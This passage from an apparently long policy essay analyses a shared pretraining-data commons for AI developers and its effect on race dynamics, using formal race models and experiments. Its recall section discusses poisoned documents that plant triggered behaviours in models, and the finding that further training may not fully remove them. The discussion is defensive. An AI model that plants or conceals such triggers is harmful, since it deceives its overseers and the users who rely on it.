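Members could also adopt snapshots at different times. If two of the five developers used each new snapshot immediately and the other three waited six months, a new fault found within those months would reach at most two of them. Developers that waited would have slightly older text, which matters less now that models can search the web. The members could take turns going first. A six-month wait would not have helped with LAION-5B, whose fault took more than three times as long to find, and waiting does not protect against faults already in the older snapshots.

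### Several corpora under common standards

The commons could also maintain three corpora instead of one. Separate teams would collect and filter them, using the same labels, provenance records and minimum exclusion list. If each corpus had an independent 2% chance of a fault, the chance that all three were faulty would be 8 in a million. If half of each corpus's risk came from pages that all three teams collect, that chance would be about 1%. Three corpora would therefore protect well against bad filters and careless staff, but hardly at all against text that an attacker has spread across the web.

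Three teams would cost up to three times as much as one, which would cancel part of the saving that made sharing attractive. A mistake on the exclusion list would still affect all three corpora, which is another reason to keep the binding part short and let each team decide the rest. If the leading developers were members, the extra cost would be small compared with that of a training run, and three corpora would be worth paying for. A commons of universities and small companies could probably afford only one, and would have to rely on review and staggered adoption.

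### Recalling a faulty snapshot

Some faults will get through anyway, so the steward needs a recall procedure like the ones food companies use. The steward would first tell every member which documents are faulty. Members would then look up those documents' fingerprints in their training records, report which models had used them, and stop any training run still using them. The lookup should take hours if the records are complete, but a developer with incomplete records might never find out which of its models had used the documents.

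The first warning should be confidential, because other attackers could learn what had worked from a public notice that named poisoned documents. Software companies often keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while they repair it, for the same reason. A commons could set a similar deadline.

What members do next depends on the danger. Retraining a model already in use from scratch could take months. Further training on clean text is quicker and may weaken a planted behaviour, but Souly and colleagues' results do not show that it removes the behaviour completely. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and checking their commands before they run, which helps even if nobody knows the trigger. Each developer could also keep an older model, trained on a different snapshot, so that users such as hospitals could switch to it, though it would be less capable.

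All of this depends on the developer still controlling the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, as the copies of Stable Diffusion showed. Developers of open-weight models should therefore be the last to adopt a new snapshot, after hosted models have used it for several months. They also need shared text the most, so the delay would hurt them most.

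## Estimating the effect on the race between developers

A data commons would affect the race between developers in at least six ways, and they don't all push in the same direction.

| Effect of a commons | Likely result for the race | Developers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous text no longer leaves a developer behind its rivals | Slower | Those that would filter if others did |
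| Text costs less, so more developers enter | Faster | Start-ups, universities and open developers |
| Members' models become more alike in ability | Could go either way | Those just behind the leaders |
| Money saved on text goes into computing power and post-training | Slightly faster | Those with small budgets |
| Joint work builds trust between rivals | Slower | Those that help to run the commons |
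| Access depends on meeting safety duties | Slower | Those that need the text |

Nobody has measured these effects for a data commons, so the evidence comes from mathematical models of races, a laboratory experiment and other fields where rivals have cooperated.

### The cost of filtering and the money saved on text

A developer that filters its pretraining data while others don't may fall behind, and a commons is supposed to remove that penalty. The penalty is already small for biology, judging by O'Brien and colleagues' results. Reflection AI still left a biology filter out of Beam, which suggests that competition isn't the only reason developers don't filter. The penalty is larger for hacking, as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed, but an exclusion list would do little to limit that skill. A commons would therefore relieve competitive pressure mostly in biology, where there is already little of it.

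Cheaper text also frees money for other things. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a new model, and a shared corpus saves it $40 million. Spending the savings on computing would increase its budget for everything other than text by about 2%, which would hardly change its position. A start-up with $50 million could not have afforded that much text, so the corpus may determine whether it can enter the race.

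In a well-known 1988 paper, Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin modeled whether two companies do more research when they plan it together or separately. The companies sell the same product and do research to cut their costs. In the model, planning together increases research if more than half of the benefit of one company's research leaks to the other, because the companies no longer mind helping each other. If less than half leaks, they do less research together because they stop trying to outdo each other.

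A review of hazardous text helps other developers almost as much as the one that does it, since everyone benefits from a good list of such text. Developers would therefore probably do more of these reviews if they worked together. A developer's methods for building post-training tasks help its rivals much less. Pooling those methods would be more likely to slow the race, but they are what developers most want to keep to themselves.

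Fourteen rival American chipmakers founded Sematech, a joint research consortium, in 1987 with government support. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that membership cut a company's own research spending by about 9%, presumably because members stopped repeating each other's work. But Sematech was meant to help American companies compete with Japanese ones. A commons of American AI developers could likewise save its members money while making the race with China more intense.

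### A model in which close races are dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ |
| µ | The range of possible capability |
| s | A team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk) |
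| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then get a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk as long as

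s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition, up to 1. If two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If their capabilities are 1.3 and 1.2, the chance is 90%.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall risk. When µ is at least as large as e, it is

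risk = 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ)

When µ is smaller than e, the last term drops out. For two teams with a range of 2 and enmity of 1, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 0.42.

| Teams | Range µ | Enmity e | µ / e | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.42 |

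Halving the range raises the risk for two teams from 0.42 to 0.67, and having five teams instead of two raises it to 0.83. Halving enmity brings the risk for five teams back down to 0.67. For a given number of teams, only the ratio of range to enmity matters. Writing R for µ/e turns the formula into

risk = 1 − R / (n + 1) + (R − 1)ⁿ⁺¹ / ((n + 1)Rⁿ)

so halving the range and halving enmity cancel out exactly. The figures are far too crude to be forecasts, but they help to compare the sizes of different changes.

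### Reading a commons into the model

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss shared data. In their model, µ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. Treating a commons as a smaller µ is an interpretation of the model, not one of its results, and it assumes that shared text would bring developers' capabilities closer together. If the corpus improved every developer equally, the gaps between them would stay the same, and so would the risk. The gaps would shrink only if weaker developers gained more, which is plausible because they are the ones short of text.

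The leading developers depend little on shared text, so a commons would probably narrow the gap between them only slightly, if at all. If the range fell by 5%, from 2 to 1.9, the risk for two bitter rivals would rise from 0.42 to 0.43. A third serious contender would raise it to 0.53, and enmity would have to fall by about 30% to offset that. A new developer joining the race therefore matters more than a narrower gap, provided that the newcomer is good enough to threaten the leader. In this model the leader responds only to the team in second place, so developers who join further back don't change the risk.

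A commons could also reduce how far safety work sets a developer back in the race. If full safety lowered a team's score by k points instead of 1, its score would be c − ks, which has the same effect as dividing the range by k. Reducing this loss by 10% would lower the risk for two teams from 0.42 to 0.38. But that is 10% of the loss from all of a developer's safety work, including testing and monitoring, and shared filtering would reduce it by much less.

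Lower enmity would help most, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects as one way to achieve it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give an idea of how big a change would be needed. They extend the same model with a pledge by which the winner gives away a share τ of its profits. The pledge makes losing less painful, and so multiplies enmity by

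(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

where d measures how little the companies value the causes that receive the money. If d is 0.4, so that they regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, halving enmity takes a pledge of 62.5% of the profits. Running an archive together is a far smaller commitment. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged safety information since 2025 without leaving the race, although nobody knows how hard they would have raced otherwise.

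### What rivals learn about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, but in real races luck matters too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for it in a race between two states. A state that leads by L, counting both capability and the speed gained by skipping precautions, wins with probability

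1 / (1 + exp(−mL))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small shortcut is more likely to bring victory.

Decisiveness also determines whether the race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. They may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and both cut corners on safety. In an example with a range of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, open knowledge is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

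Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4, it had built 40. Accurate information might have calmed that race. But when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the Americans could see how close the contest was and sped up. These cases show how the model could apply to real events, but they don't test it.

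A careless steward would let members of the commons learn a lot about their rivals. Dues that rise with computing power would show how much each developer was using, and joint perplexity tests would show how well its models were doing. Progress in pretraining follows fairly predictably from spending, which suggests a decisive race in which revealing these details is dangerous. The steward should therefore keep dues and scores confidential and tell other members only whether a developer has met its obligations.

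Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. The danger is greater in these races, partly because each side relies on the other's precautions. This version fits open-weight models better, since a model ranked tenth can still help somebody make a weapon. A minimum standard for filtering would also help most in this kind of race, because it would apply to developers who will never win.

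### Helping the developers who are behind

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show that a close rival isn't always a threat, although it is in the models described so far. Their model has two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. More capable versions are more likely both to win and to cause a shared disaster.

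When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state holds back until it has caught up, so helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous. When enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version because it can't win any other way. Catching up lowers the risk in that case by removing the need to gamble. A commons that narrowed the gaps between developers could therefore make a less hostile race more dangerous and a more hostile one safer.

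Their model also predicts that people will respond to safer technology by taking more risks, as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Some safety improvements lead states to deploy more dangerous versions of the technology than they otherwise would. A developer might similarly treat a shared filter as a reason to release a more capable open-weight model earlier. The steward should tell members exactly which danger a filter reduces, so they don't take a biology filter as evidence that a model is safe in other ways.

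*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Players competed in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

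Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players facing a higher maximum risk would choose safe development more often, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers did find that players responded to each other, but only in later, exploratory analysis. In their fullest analysis, which covered 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one, other things being equal.

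Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, unlike a disaster that harms everyone, and no group tried sharing anything. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for helping developers catch up. It supports audits somewhat better, because developers who can see their rivals following the rules may be more willing to follow them too.

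### More contenders and a bigger prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development. In the model, three companies pass through a dangerous period that begins when AI automates the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for research. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is 6%.

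The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the comparisons mean more than the levels. Two forces drive the racing. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A company accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule.

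Adding companies raises this threshold. Two companies would put 11% of their computing into research, with a 53% probability of catastrophe. Four would put in 95%, the most that the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe would be 81%. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger comes from additional companies that could win. To join them, a company would still need an enormous amount of computing power, which a free corpus would not provide.

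More sharing can also slow the race. If every company immediately published all its findings about capabilities, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. A text commons would fall far short of that, because members would still keep their post-training methods and computing power to themselves. Gan warns that delayed publication gives the publisher a head start. Exclusive-use periods for new text would do the same on a small scale, so they should be short for the leading developers.

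If companies' AI models were similar, customers could switch easily between them, which might make arriving first less valuable. If arriving first mattered half as much, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 49%. But shared pretraining text alone is unlikely to make the leading companies' AI models that similar, because much of what distinguishes them comes later in training.

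### Warnings that encourage rivals

A developer can learn from a rival's safety warning that it is falling behind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders to the need to act, but it also showed other developers that such a model was possible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model of voluntary warnings, but notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

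In Ding's model, a laboratory with proof of a danger can warn the public or stay silent. A rival that sees a warning speeds up if it thinks the probability that the laboratory is well advanced is at least u. Let q be the actual proportion of laboratories with such proof that are well advanced. If q is no higher than u, warnings don't spur rivals. If q is higher, a warning makes the rival speed up with probability b/b†, or 1 if that is smaller, where

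b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

Here b is the laboratory's benefit from warning, K_H is what it loses from the rival's acceleration if it is well advanced, and K_L is what it loses if it is not.

Suppose q is 0.6, u is 0.5, K_H is 4, K_L is 2 and b is 3. Then b† is 8, and 37.5% of warnings make the rival speed up. If a reward for reporting raises b to 4, that share rises to 50%. If reporting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the reward also raises the share of dangerous findings that laboratories report from 9% to 12%. The reward therefore produces a third more warnings, and each one is more likely to make the rival speed up.

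More encouragingly, Ding also proves that if a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would harm it too, its warnings lower the expected risk even when they lead rivals to speed up. Large outside rewards can undo this. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce the chance that each public warning makes a rival speed up.

Additions to an exclusion list would be warnings of this kind. A member that reported an obscure paper on viruses might reveal that its own model had learned something dangerous from it. The steward should accept such reports in confidence, add documents in batches, and never name the members that reported them. It should also not pay members for each report.

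### What access can buy

Under conditional access, developers get the corpus only if they accept safety duties, such as applying the exclusion list to their private text. A developer that considers only its own costs will agree when A > d, where A is the value of access compared with its best alternative and d is the cost of the duties.

For ordinary web pages, A is at most what the developer would spend to do its own crawl of the web. Common Crawl runs on a few million dollars a year, so a leading developer would give up access rather than accept duties that cost much more, such as retraining one large model after a breach. Newly digitised books might be worth tens of millions, but even that is little to a company that spends billions. Conditional access to text therefore gives the steward almost no leverage over the leading developers.

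For an open developer that depends on the archives, A could be almost the whole value of its model. The steward could therefore require the broad biology filter for open-weight models, but this would burden the developers with the least money, while those with the most capable models stayed outside the commons.

In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a related bargain in which the leader of a race shares some discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons and nine have, though military alliances also help explain why so few have.

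The bargain works only for some gaps between the two sides. When the rewards of winning are high, a rival far behind can't pressure the leader into a deal, and one close behind presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. Regular payments fail because the leader stops paying once it is safely ahead, and so does a single payment, since the rival can take the money and keep racing. Continued sharing of knowledge works better because the rival can still resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

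A developer gets the full benefit of a snapshot as soon as it downloads the data, so the steward would have more influence if it kept providing benefits, such as new books every few months and fresh tests. Even then, a developer would weigh those benefits against the profits from ignoring the rules.

Leading developers might respond better to pressure on their reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. A public register of developers that had passed an audit would let recruits and customers see which ones filter their pretraining data.

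Developers may also hesitate because they don't want to be the only ones that filter. Bova and colleagues propose a pledge that takes effect only when every competitor has signed it. An exclusion list could work the same way, becoming binding only once all the leading developers had joined. Any one company could then block it, so the commons' founders might settle for five of the six and accept that the last would benefit from the others' restraint.

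### American and Chinese members

A commons could ease the race between American companies and still leave each of them afraid of falling behind China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would make it much harder for them to cooperate on safety research. It also predicts that officials would tolerate a serious risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. A race would therefore make a joint commons harder for the two countries to create, even as it increased their need for one.

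Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model implies that a more bitter rivalry strengthens the case for letting a capable rival catch up, but makes the leader less willing to allow it. American officials would probably object to a shared corpus even if it contained little that Chinese developers couldn't collect themselves. After NIH's sudden ban on Chinese institutions, Chinese developers would have good reason not to rely on a steward under American law.

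An exclusion list would be easier to share, because it would give neither side a more capable model. But its most sensitive part would reveal which knowledge each country's experts consider most dangerous, and both governments would want to keep that secret. A more realistic start would be one steward in each country, with the two publishing their broad keyword lists and warning each other about poisoned text. They could also compare their filters on a shared sample of fairly harmless biology papers, without exchanging their classifiers.

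There is some political support for this. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and praises the White House for taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Such a hotline would be a good way to share warnings about poisoned documents, since developers in both countries train on many of the same pages.

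### Proposals to slow development directly

The main proposals of late 2026 target the pace of development rather than the training text. Amodei suggests legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits that stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader control of the pace at the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days.

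Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* goes further in one respect by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Gan's results suggest that voluntary steps by one company do much less than a common rule for all companies. If one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but it sets no limit on the speed of development.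 Gan concludes that the accord's audits could make development safer without slowing it.

A law that slowed every leading developer would therefore affect the race far more than a text commons could. But it would not remove dangerous biological knowledge from an open-weight model, which someone could misuse no matter how slowly it was developed. The two approaches could support each other, because a steward could supply the sealed tests that regulators need and a law could solve the commons' membership problem. If regulators accepted an audited exclusion list as part of a required risk assessment, even a developer with all the text it wanted would have a reason to join.
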